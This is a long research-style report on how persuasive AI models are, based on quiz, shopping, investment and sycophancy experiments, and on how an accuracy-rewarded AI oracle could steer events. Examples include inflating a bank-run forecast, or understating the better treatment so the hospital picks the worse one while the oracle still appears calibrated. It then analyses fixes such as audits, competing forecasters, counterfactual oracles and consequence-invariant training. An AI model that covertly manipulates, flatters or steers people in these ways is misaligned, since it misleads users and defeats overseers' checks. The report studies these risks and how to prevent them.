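Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments cannot show whether the advice left anyone worse off, but a quiz can. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a person paid for successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

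| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice from Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and misleading advice lowered it by 15.1. With an adviser that is honest half the time, people would average 68.8%, slightly worse than with no adviser. On these figures, the adviser would have to be honest on more than about 55% of questions to improve their accuracy. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, honest advice helped less (8.3 points) and misleading advice hurt more (17.5 points).

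The quiz takers did become more careful. Their willingness to follow Claude's misleading arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their willingness to follow honest ones did not clearly decline. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. But people can learn this way only from questions where they can already recognise a bad answer, and they mostly consult an oracle about things they can't judge for themselves.

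A smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), compared manipulative AI agents with a neutral one among 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. People given a manipulative agent were more likely to shift towards harmful options and away from the best one.

### Purchases and investments

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of eBooks each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of them randomly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people picked one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. The figure was 61.2% when the chatbot was told to persuade, and 40.7% when it was told to persuade without being noticed. Only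 14.6% of people in that last group reported any bias.

The tactics resemble the selection and emphasis that could steer a council choosing between two bridges. The models rarely made things up. The strongest predictors of a customer choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is only a correlation, and customers who were easier to persuade may have drawn out different tactics. Still, a reviewer who checked only the claims about the recommended book would have missed much of what the models were doing.

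Regret was also a poor sign that someone had been persuaded. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the promotion, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps many of them liked the book. The sponsored titles were chosen at random from popular lists, so a poor choice did little harm.

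In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used topics where bad advice would normally matter more. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour one of two invented investment funds. One version was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that were also slanted towards one option.

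In the finance experiments, both versions were better than the cards at getting people to switch funds and to stake bonus money on their strategy. The results for health supplements were weaker. The AI had no clear effect on what people did, and in one comparison the version told not to deceive was less effective than the cards. In the policy experiments, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second, yet the two versions changed minds about equally often. Screening an answer for guilt trips and false urgency may therefore remove little of its influence.

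*Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes said they later followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. But it also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

### Flattery and dependence

An answer can also do damage by agreeing with the person who asked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, although the researchers had selected only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

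Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those with the flattering model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when people only imagined being in someone else's quarrel. In messages to the other person, half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. There was no neutral adviser for comparison, so the criticism may explain some of the difference.

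Participants rated the flattering model's answers as higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. The paper uses "dependence" to mean this stated intention, since nobody tracked whether participants came back. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Because users rate flattery more highly, training on their approval comes to favour it.

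Flattery may also be hard to spot by looking for a consistent bias. An oracle biased towards repairing bridges would favour repair for every council, but a flattering oracle would favour whichever option each mayor wanted, repair or replacement, so its errors would not consistently favour either one.

### What makes an answer more persuasive?

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplies. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims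 accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Length and speed changed together with the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the advantage.

Accuracy need not fall as persuasion rises. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. However, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the claims was false. Training a model only to persuade would therefore do nothing to keep it accurate. Accurate claims can also mislead by omission, as a researcher warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

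Most of these experiments steered an existing model with written instructions. Velez and colleagues point out that further training can make a model more persuasive, so a determined company may be able to sway people more than their covert chatbot did.

The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile worked significantly better, and another in which personalisation made only a small difference. In the eBook experiment, tailoring a description to the customer was associated with customers choosing sponsored books more often, though less strongly than disparaging the alternatives was. None of these experiments tested an adviser that had spent years answering the same official's questions.

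Studies of confident language have also produced conflicting results. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did, and that these words were associated with greater success at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI models used fewer of these words than people did but were still more persuasive.

### Do warnings and labels help?

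A short warning can make an AI much less persuasive, at least in political conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI that was trying to change their view on a political question. Some first read a few sentences warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for did not measurably reduce it further.

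Labels were much less effective. In the eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without any disclosure. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked equally well whether people believed the advice came from an AI or a person, although they said they trusted the AI less. The quiz takers also knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

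It is unclear why the political warning worked so much better. It may be because the warning described a tactic to look out for, whereas a label only identifies a source or sponsor. Another possible explanation is that people tend to already have political opinions they are ready to defend, but few have an opinion about a novel they have never heard of. If the second explanation is right, warnings will help an oracle's typical user least, because she asks when she has no view yet.

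Warned people might discount a balanced answer just as heavily as one meant to persuade. The warning experiments couldn't test this, because every AI in them was trying to persuade. A health ministry that halved the weight it gave to every forecast would lose much of the benefit of having an oracle. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, but they say future work needs to find out how to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

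### The readers nobody has tested

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers in sessions of less than half an hour, with a few pounds or dollars at stake. In the experiments on choices, they usually weren't allowed to look anything up. Liu and colleagues banned web searches during the quiz, Salvi and colleagues asked people not to search for information about the books, and Akbulut and colleagues used funds and supplements that did not exist. These restrictions helped isolate the effect of the advice, but they also meant that the experiments measured it without any answer review. An official who has a week, a library and a sceptical colleague to help check an answer should do better than these participants.

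Knowing more about an issue may help people resist an AI's persuasion, but it is hard to estimate how much. In the Hackenburg experiments, greater knowledge reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only from 7.0 points among less informed people to 5.4 among the better informed. Professionals sometimes follow wrong AI advice even in their own field, and models have misled the evaluators who were grading them.

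The systems tested also differ from a superintelligent oracle. They were models available to the public between 2024 and 2026, and nearly all were following a researcher's instruction to push people in a particular direction. A much more capable system could have more knowledge than any of its reviewers and predict what they would check. No experiment has tested trained reviewers with time and independent sources against such a system, and the numbers above can't simply be scaled up to predict whether it would mislead them.

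## Would an oracle rewarded only for accuracy try to influence events?

Nearly all the AI models in those experiments pushed people in some direction because a researcher had told them to. An oracle graded only on the accuracy of its forecasts would have no such instruction. Under a proper scoring rule, it would also get its best expected score by reporting what it believes, but only for events the forecast cannot affect, such as rain. Many questions people would bring to an oracle are about what other people will do, and those people may read the answer and act on it.

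### Forecasts that change the outcome

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a family who learn that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a child will do at school. They buy more books, and the model then makes predictions about a home it helped to change. A performative prediction can prevent the event it predicts or bring it about, as when a forecast of a petrol shortage causes one by sending drivers out to fill their tanks.

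The function *f*(*p*) gives the chance of the event after the forecaster announces *p*. For rain, *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p*. A fixed point is a forecast for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still accurate after people hear it and react.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* recounts that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved in 1954 that a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after the public reacts to it, always exists if the reaction changes continuously with the forecast. If the reaction jumps, there may be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a stylised Covid example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which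 is otherwise certain to happen. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the outbreak impossible, and any other forecast makes it certain, so no forecast can be right.

### The bank run

When there are several fixed points, they can differ a great deal in what they do to people. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the newspaper's AI announces a chance *p* of a run, and the depositors react. The chance of a run is then

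*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product of the three brackets is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 90%, enough of them rush to the bank to make the chance 90%. The middle fixed point is unstable, because announcing slightly more than 60% pushes the chance even higher.

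Suppose the AI's reward is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative. The figures in this table are this report's own calculations from the formula.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (best low report) | 8.6% | −0.301 |
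| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% (best report overall) | 93.7% | −0.252 |

The oracle earns the same score for announcing 10% as for announcing 90%, although announcing 90% makes a bank run nine times as likely. The score depends only on how well the forecast matches the outcome, not on the depositors' losses.

The report with the highest expected score is 97.3%, which is not a fixed point, because announcing it makes the chance of a run 93.7%. This overstatement lowers the AI's expected score by about 0.018. But a run that is 93.7% likely is easier to predict than one that is 90% likely, and this raises the expected score by about 0.091 compared with announcing 90%. So an AI that chose its report only to maximise its expected score would make a run very likely at a bank that could have had a 90% chance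 of avoiding one.

The AI would do this without any preference for bank runs. If the precarious fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, it would do best by announcing 2.7%. Readers would not easily catch this. If the newspaper made the same forecast about a hundred similar banks, around 94 would suffer runs, and most people would take that as proof of an excellent forecaster.

### How common and how large are the errors?

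The bank run example illustrates a common problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reactions under which the best report is not a fixed point, even if only one fixed point exists and the public responds only weakly to the forecast. They also show that, if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, a report other than complete certainty is almost never both the best report and a fixed point. This is because, near a fixed point, a slight exaggeration loses the forecaster very little score through inaccuracy and gains more by making the outcome slightly more predictable.

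They also limit how large the exaggeration can be. With the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the actual chance by at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from 50%. Suppose an honest forecast of 80% would make the actual chance 80%, and each 5 points added to the forecast raise that chance by 1 point, so the influence is 0.2. The forecaster does best by announcing 90%, after which the event happens 82% of the time. The gap of 8 points equals the limit, 0.2 × 40. But this lowers the expected penalty only from 0.160 to 0.154, so a system that was not very good at finding the best report could easily miss it.

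To estimate the typical error, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly generated reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the simulations finished. The average error of the best report was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. These were toy cases with linear reactions, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the way people really react to forecasts.

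Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a scoring rule that makes the error as small as one likes when a question has only two possible answers and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But every such rule rewards accuracy far more for some forecasts than for others. A human forecaster might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and an AI trained with such a rule might become much worse at forecasts near one-half. The rule would still favour some fixed points over others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

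In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry more about where these incentives lead than about the size of any one error. A forecaster that can choose among outcomes does best with those that are easy to predict, and they point out that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. People may go along with a forecast of disaster even when none of them wants it to come true. For example, if an oracle predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, even though all of them would prefer the price to rise. If people do reject futures that look bad, the oracle does best with predictable futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast, even if they are not good.

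### Advice about two treatments

One way to avoid the outbreak problem is to ask the oracle for a separate forecast for each possible response. It would then report that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are true whatever the officials decide, which is why Boeken and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts. They work only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the officials' response. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home without being told to, the chance of an outbreak without official distancing would again depend on what the oracle had announced.

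Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example, which applies to any choice between two actions. Suppose a hospital is choosing between treatment A, which cures 50% of patients, and treatment B, which cures 25%. It asks an adviser for each treatment's chance of a cure and uses the treatment with the higher forecast. The adviser knows the true figures and earns the logarithmic score on the treatment that the hospital uses.

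- If the adviser reports 50% and 25%, the hospital uses A, and the adviser's expected score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- If the adviser reports 20% and 25%, the hospital uses B, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The adviser therefore scores better by understating how well the better treatment works. Patients then get the worse treatment, whose outcome is easier to predict, and half as many recover. Boeken and colleagues find the same incentive with the quadratic score, where understating lowers the expected penalty from 0.25 to about 0.19.

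This kind of steering leaves less evidence than the bank run. The adviser says that B will cure a quarter of patients, and it does. The only false statement is about A, which no patient receives, so a hospital that checked every forecast against its own records would find the adviser perfectly calibrated.

The adviser does not always gain by misleading the hospital. If the treatments cured 75% and 50% of patients, the better one would also be more predictable, so the adviser would do best by being honest. But when every option is more likely to fail than to succeed, the best one is the hardest to predict. A hospital asking about a disease that kills most patients even with treatment would therefore be misled about its best option.

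Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring formula cannot solve this if the hospital scores a single adviser, always takes the option that looks best, and uses a rule that treats all outcomes alike. Each proposed fix drops at least one of these conditions.

### Audits

The simplest fix is to audit the forecaster and penalize misreporting. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan models an audit that is more likely to catch a large misreport than a small one. If a strictly proper scoring rule is also used, such audits reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it. The earlier forecaster gained by announcing 90% when 80% was honest. By Chan's formula, an expected audit penalty of 2.4 times the squared misreport would bring its best report down to 82%. A larger penalty would bring that report closer to 80%, but no finite penalty would bring it to exactly 80%.

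Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee whatever happens, instead of rewarding accuracy. Its report can then affect its payoff only through the audit, so it does best by reporting honestly. This makes sense for a human expert on a salary, but Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The model also depends implicitly on the auditor having some access to the truth, as Chan acknowledges, but an auditor who knew the real chance of a bank run wouldn't need the forecast.

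Another problem is that Chan's standard defines an honest forecast by the chance of the event before the forecast. In one of the paper's models, a confident election forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home, so an honest forecast of 90% would cut the favourite's real chance to about 64%. That forecast would pass the audit but badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

### Forecasters who compete

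In Hudson's scheme, the hospital asks at least two advisers and rewards each one with its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment would raise every adviser's accuracy score by the same amount, so no adviser's reward would change.

The hospital also needs a rule for combining the advisers' reports. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more hopeful report about each treatment. Suppose the first adviser gives A a 20% chance of a cure, the second gives it the true 50%, and both honestly give B 25%. The hospital uses A. The first adviser's expected score is −0.92 and the second's is −0.69, so their expected rewards are −0.22 and +0.22. If both had said 20%, the hospital would have used B and both would have earned zero, but either could have gained 0.22 by telling the truth. If both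 tell the truth, neither can gain by changing its report.

Hudson proves that, if all the advisers know the true chances, the hospital chooses the best treatment and hears the truth about it in every equilibrium of this contest. Averaging the reports also works with two advisers, if the hospital's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. The advisers have no reason to lie about rejected treatments, but within limits they aren't penalized for getting them wrong. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve the same result without treating outcomes unequally, so a developer is unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

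The proposal has had some success in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson deliberately let the training algorithm account for how each forecast would change the decision. Models trained for ordinary accuracy became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards but worse at forecasting the full set of actions, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. It worked better than removing the incentive to steer, and it worked best when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

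The assumption of shared knowledge still looks like the weak point. Two real advisers would each know things the other didn't, and Hudson leaves the theory for that case to future work. A forecast can also influence decisions that the list of options leaves out. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecast that she won't enjoy the meal can lead her to order something cheap. Hudson suggests narrowing the choice in stages, from the cuisine to the restaurant to the dish, which keeps the number of comparisons small even with thousands of options.

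### Paying for results or correcting for luck

Boeken and colleagues offer two fixes that need only one adviser. In the first, the adviser is also rewarded for good outcomes. The hospital might award one point for each cure, plus an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2 points based on the quadratic score. An honest adviser would expect 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 points per patient, while one that steered the hospital to treatment B would expect about 0.41. The hospital must be able to put a number on every outcome. It must also know that the expected values of any two options differ by more than the largest possible bonus, or the adviser could still gain by steering.

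An oracle rewarded for cures has an incentive to bring them about, and perhaps to influence how the hospital counts them. People proposed oracles partly to avoid giving a powerful system goals of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that rewarding a predictor for bringing about desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent.

The second repair stops the adviser from gaining by making the outcome easier to predict. Part of the expected quadratic penalty, *q*(1 − *q*) for a true chance *q*, measures only how unpredictable the outcome is, and the adviser can reduce it by steering the hospital to treatment B. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating this term from the results and subtracting it, so that the adviser is penalized only for its own error. This requires at least two patients on each treatment that the hospital uses, all treated under the same forecast. The method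 is therefore feasible for a hospital with two hundred patients, but not for a newspaper with only one bank to forecast.

Even then, the adviser gains nothing by being right about a treatment that nobody receives. Hudson describes an older solution from Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder (2011), in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. With the right weighting, the adviser then has a reason to make every forecast accurate. But the hospital would occasionally have to use a treatment it believed to be worse, and few people could commit to that if the worst option were disastrous.

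### Leaving the choice to a fixed rule

None of these repairs determines which forecast the oracle should publish when several would come true if published. Jobst Heitzig's paper on set-valued oracles argues that the oracle shouldn't make that choice. In its example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-fulfilling. Whichever number the oracle picked, it would be making a decision about her company on grounds that weren't in her question.

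Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, chosen by a mathematical rule fixed in advance. The rule picks the smallest set that would still contain the resulting chance of the event if people acted on the whole answer or any part of it. In the simplest version, the set is a range. One end is the chance of the event if the oracle gave no answer, and the other is the fixed point that people would reach if they started from that chance and kept asking for an updated forecast. In the bank example, if the chance of a run without any forecast were 30%, the answer would be "10% to 30%". This assumes that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing one of the numbers in it.

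Some discretion remains, but it now belongs to the people who write the rule. The range of 10% to 30% leaves out 90%, which would also have been self-fulfilling. Another version of the rule includes every fixed point, but its answer for the bank would be "10% to 90%", which would hardly help a depositor. To apply either version, the oracle must estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, and only the answer it gives produces an outcome to check against. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

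Bengio and colleagues also have separate code, rather than the predictor, choose among fixed points using written criteria that people can audit.

### Does training produce the motive?

So far we have assumed an ideal forecaster that knows how people will react and picks whichever report maximises its expected score. There is some reason to doubt that training an AI for accuracy would produce one. The usual method trains a model on historical records, so the bank runs it predicts have already happened or not happened. Its forecasts during training can't change those outcomes, so it gains nothing by trying to influence events, and a proper scoring rule rewards honesty as usual.

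Even regular retraining on new outcomes need not reward an oracle for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a system that repeatedly adjusts its forecast to match the latest results, treating those results as given. If the newspaper's AI began by announcing 50%, the chance of a run would be 47.6%, so it would lower its next forecast to that figure, and after enough rounds it would settle near 10%. If it began at 65%, it would drift up towards 90%. Either way it ends with an honest forecast, and it is never rewarded for preferring one outcome to the other. That is much safer than an AI that picks the outcome with the best score, but depositors would still face a likely run if the process started at 65%.

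Hudson nevertheless identifies four ways the motive could arise. One is that a model may learn to search, comparing several forecasts and choosing the one with the best expected score. If it also considered how people would react to each forecast, it would do what the ideal forecaster does.

Another is selection after training. Suppose a company releases two versions of the newspaper's AI in similar towns and keeps the one with the better record. One announces 90% and the other 97.3%, and readers react as in the example. The exaggerating version scores better on average, so the company is likely to keep it, although nobody designed it to influence anyone and it may contain no plan to do so. Competition between companies could have the same effect.

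Experiments provide some evidence for this route. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested learning algorithms in environments where an algorithm could improve its performance by changing its own future inputs, for example by changing which users a recommendation system attracts. Adding meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes how the system learns, could expose a previously hidden incentive to do this. Both meta-learning and Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed tests for this behaviour, and passed them when the researchers applied a countermeasure. These were toy environments too, so the results show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does in commercial systems.

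The third route applies even to a model trained only on the past. Its forecasts never influenced anything during training, so it had no reason to learn to take account of their influence. But as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it had no reason to learn to ignore that influence either, because it never saw a case in which a forecast should have influenced the outcome and didn't. Training on the past therefore doesn't settle whether the model will consider the effects of its forecasts. Its training data probably include people reasoning about how their own predictions will be received. When someone later asks it about next year's share prices, it might treat its own answer as one of the causes and look for a self-fulfilling one.

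In the last route, developers may build powerful models by some process other than the gradual numerical adjustment used today. Hudson says little about what that process might be, so this route is hard to assess.

The routes need different precautions. A company can prevent selection by never using live results to choose between models, which is part of what Bengio and colleagues require. But a model trained only on old records could still take account of its own influence once people began to read its answers.

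## Can an oracle be made indifferent to the effects of its answers?

A company that never trains its oracle on live results removes one reason for the oracle to steer events, but also loses the best evidence of how well the oracle forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a way to keep some of that evidence. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing from what people do after reading its other answers.

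### Grading only the unread answers

For the newspaper that wants to know whether a bank will suffer a run, the design works like this:

1. The newspaper asks its question, and the oracle writes an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, the draw triggers an "erasure event".
3. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to find out whether the run happened, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
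4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is the chance of an erasure multiplied by its expected score after one. The other 99 cases in 100 add nothing, whatever the oracle writes. After an erasure, nobody has read the answer, so it cannot affect the bank, just as a forecast cannot affect the rain. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected outcome given that nobody reads the report.

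Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% when the newspaper prints no forecast. The ideal forecaster in the previous section did best by announcing 97.3%, because the announcement made a run likely. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when the newspaper prints nothing, so it would score very badly with that answer and reports 30% instead. By the earlier formula, printing that figure would calm a few depositors and lower the actual chance to about 25%.

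For the same reason, the oracle gains no reward by using an answer to persuade the staff to release it. They would have to read the answer to be persuaded, and in that case the reward is already fixed at zero. The draw must be unpredictable, though. If the oracle could tell that its answer would be read, it would get zero reward whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to give a good answer.

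### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6.

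The network learned only from the erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the published predictions did not fall to zero, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that then made 7.8.

A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because the company would then have made 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle that was retrained after each published forecast would have moved towards that figure, from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5. It would eventually have become accurate, and the company would have made 75% more than without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle does not drift in this way, but its published forecast is wrong.

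### What the design cannot do

How much that error matters depends on the question. In the Covid example, where officials impose distancing whenever the forecast is above 50%, no published forecast could be accurate. A counterfactual oracle can still answer that an outbreak is certain if officials hear nothing. This warning is useful because officials who hear it act and prevent the outbreak. A depositor, however, wants to know what will happen after everyone else has read the newspaper, and the oracle predicts what would happen if they read nothing.

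The world in which nobody reads the oracle's answer also becomes less like the usual one as people come to depend on the oracle. If a health ministry has planned every flu season around the oracle's forecast, its officials have to improvise if a forecast is erased, and the oracle's answer describes a winter in which they do.

This design works only for questions that a machine can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the scoring system gets the result. A hospital would have to run that trial without seeing a forecast that might have warned against it. If one answer in 100 is erased, the oracle gets feedback on only about one answer in 100. Asking many questions at once helps, because all the answers can then be scored after a single erasure, and the design doesn't limit the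 length of an answer.

The least obvious restriction is on what people do after an erasure. If the ministry sees a blank screen and puts the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle can anticipate this. Its best answer then assumes that the ministry will read the second oracle's forecast, which may change the outcome on which the first oracle is scored. If the second oracle is a copy of the first, the two will probably give the same forecast, and it can again be self-fulfilling. An office that reran the question whenever the screen was blank would therefore defeat the design without noticing.

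### Erasures that happen only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a version that never withholds a real answer. The system first learns a model of how the world works. It then changes one thing in the model, so that people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle writes. It looks for the answer that best predicts events in this altered model, and shows that answer to people in the real world. Holtman uses the term counterfactual planning for the general method, in which a system works out what would be best in a deliberately unreal world and then does it in the real one.

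Real people never see a blank screen, so the system has no records of how they respond to one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures would supply those records. Holtman suggests using records from times when people asked about something else. For example, the weeks in which a ministry asked only about hospital parking would show how demand for vaccine develops when nobody has forecast it. That might work for vaccine, but it would be less convincing for a bank that the newspaper writes about every day. Without any erasures, there is also nothing to check the result against. The warning about second oracles applies here too, because people in the altered model might respond to a blank screen by consulting one.

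Both designs rely on the oracle choosing its answers to earn the reward its designers specified. If training has given it a different goal, setting the reward to zero may not make it indifferent.

### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues therefore begin with training. They want a "disinterested" predictor, one with no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and preferences about what happens. They aim for a highly intelligent system with little ability to act and no preferences.

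A model could pick up preferences from its training text, since people write to persuade, sell and defend themselves. Suppose a construction firm has published fifty leaflets saying that the town's old bridge is dangerous. A model that learns to continue text will learn to write more such leaflets. Bengio and colleagues would instead convert each leaflet into a record that this firm made this claim on this date, which is true even if the claim is false. A model trained on these records then has to explain why the firm made the claim fifty times, whether because the bridge is dangerous or because the firm wants a contract to work on it.

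They call this step contextualization, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises it as teaching the system to tell "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results enter the data as plain facts. For any other claim, the system must treat its truth as one possible explanation and estimate its probability. People can then ask about the bridge itself and get an answer that isn't an imitation of what people usually say about bridges.

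Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for converting the text, not a finished procedure. They also acknowledge that nearly all the data outside mathematics and science will be claims. The predictor may therefore get little practice at stating plain facts about subjects like politics. They expect it to carry over the distinction between facts and claims from other subjects, because a single fact can explain what many different people say. But they list this among the assumptions that need testing.

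### Training that ignores consequences

The other half of the proposal is consequence-invariant training. The training process may not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, in the world. If a forecast causes a bank run, later training data may include the bank run, but only as another event to explain.

This doesn't stop the predictor from forecasting the effects of its own answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The problem is that he chooses a prediction he can make come true. During training, the predictor never makes that choice. Fornasiere and colleagues, who credit the idea to Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, say it is only asked questions of the form "What would be the chance of this event if you were to answer 10%?",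 and then the same for 60% or 90%. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If nothing in the past distinguishes two possible futures, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails, training must treat a predictor exactly as it would treat the same predictor with those futures swapped.

In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step. Any chance of going up that the predictor announces becomes the true chance, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could announce 75% whenever the number was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above. Its predictions would always be right, but they would also move the number to +5. A predictor that used −5 as its threshold would be equally accurate and would move the number to −5, and consequence-invariant training cannot favor one predictor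 over the other.

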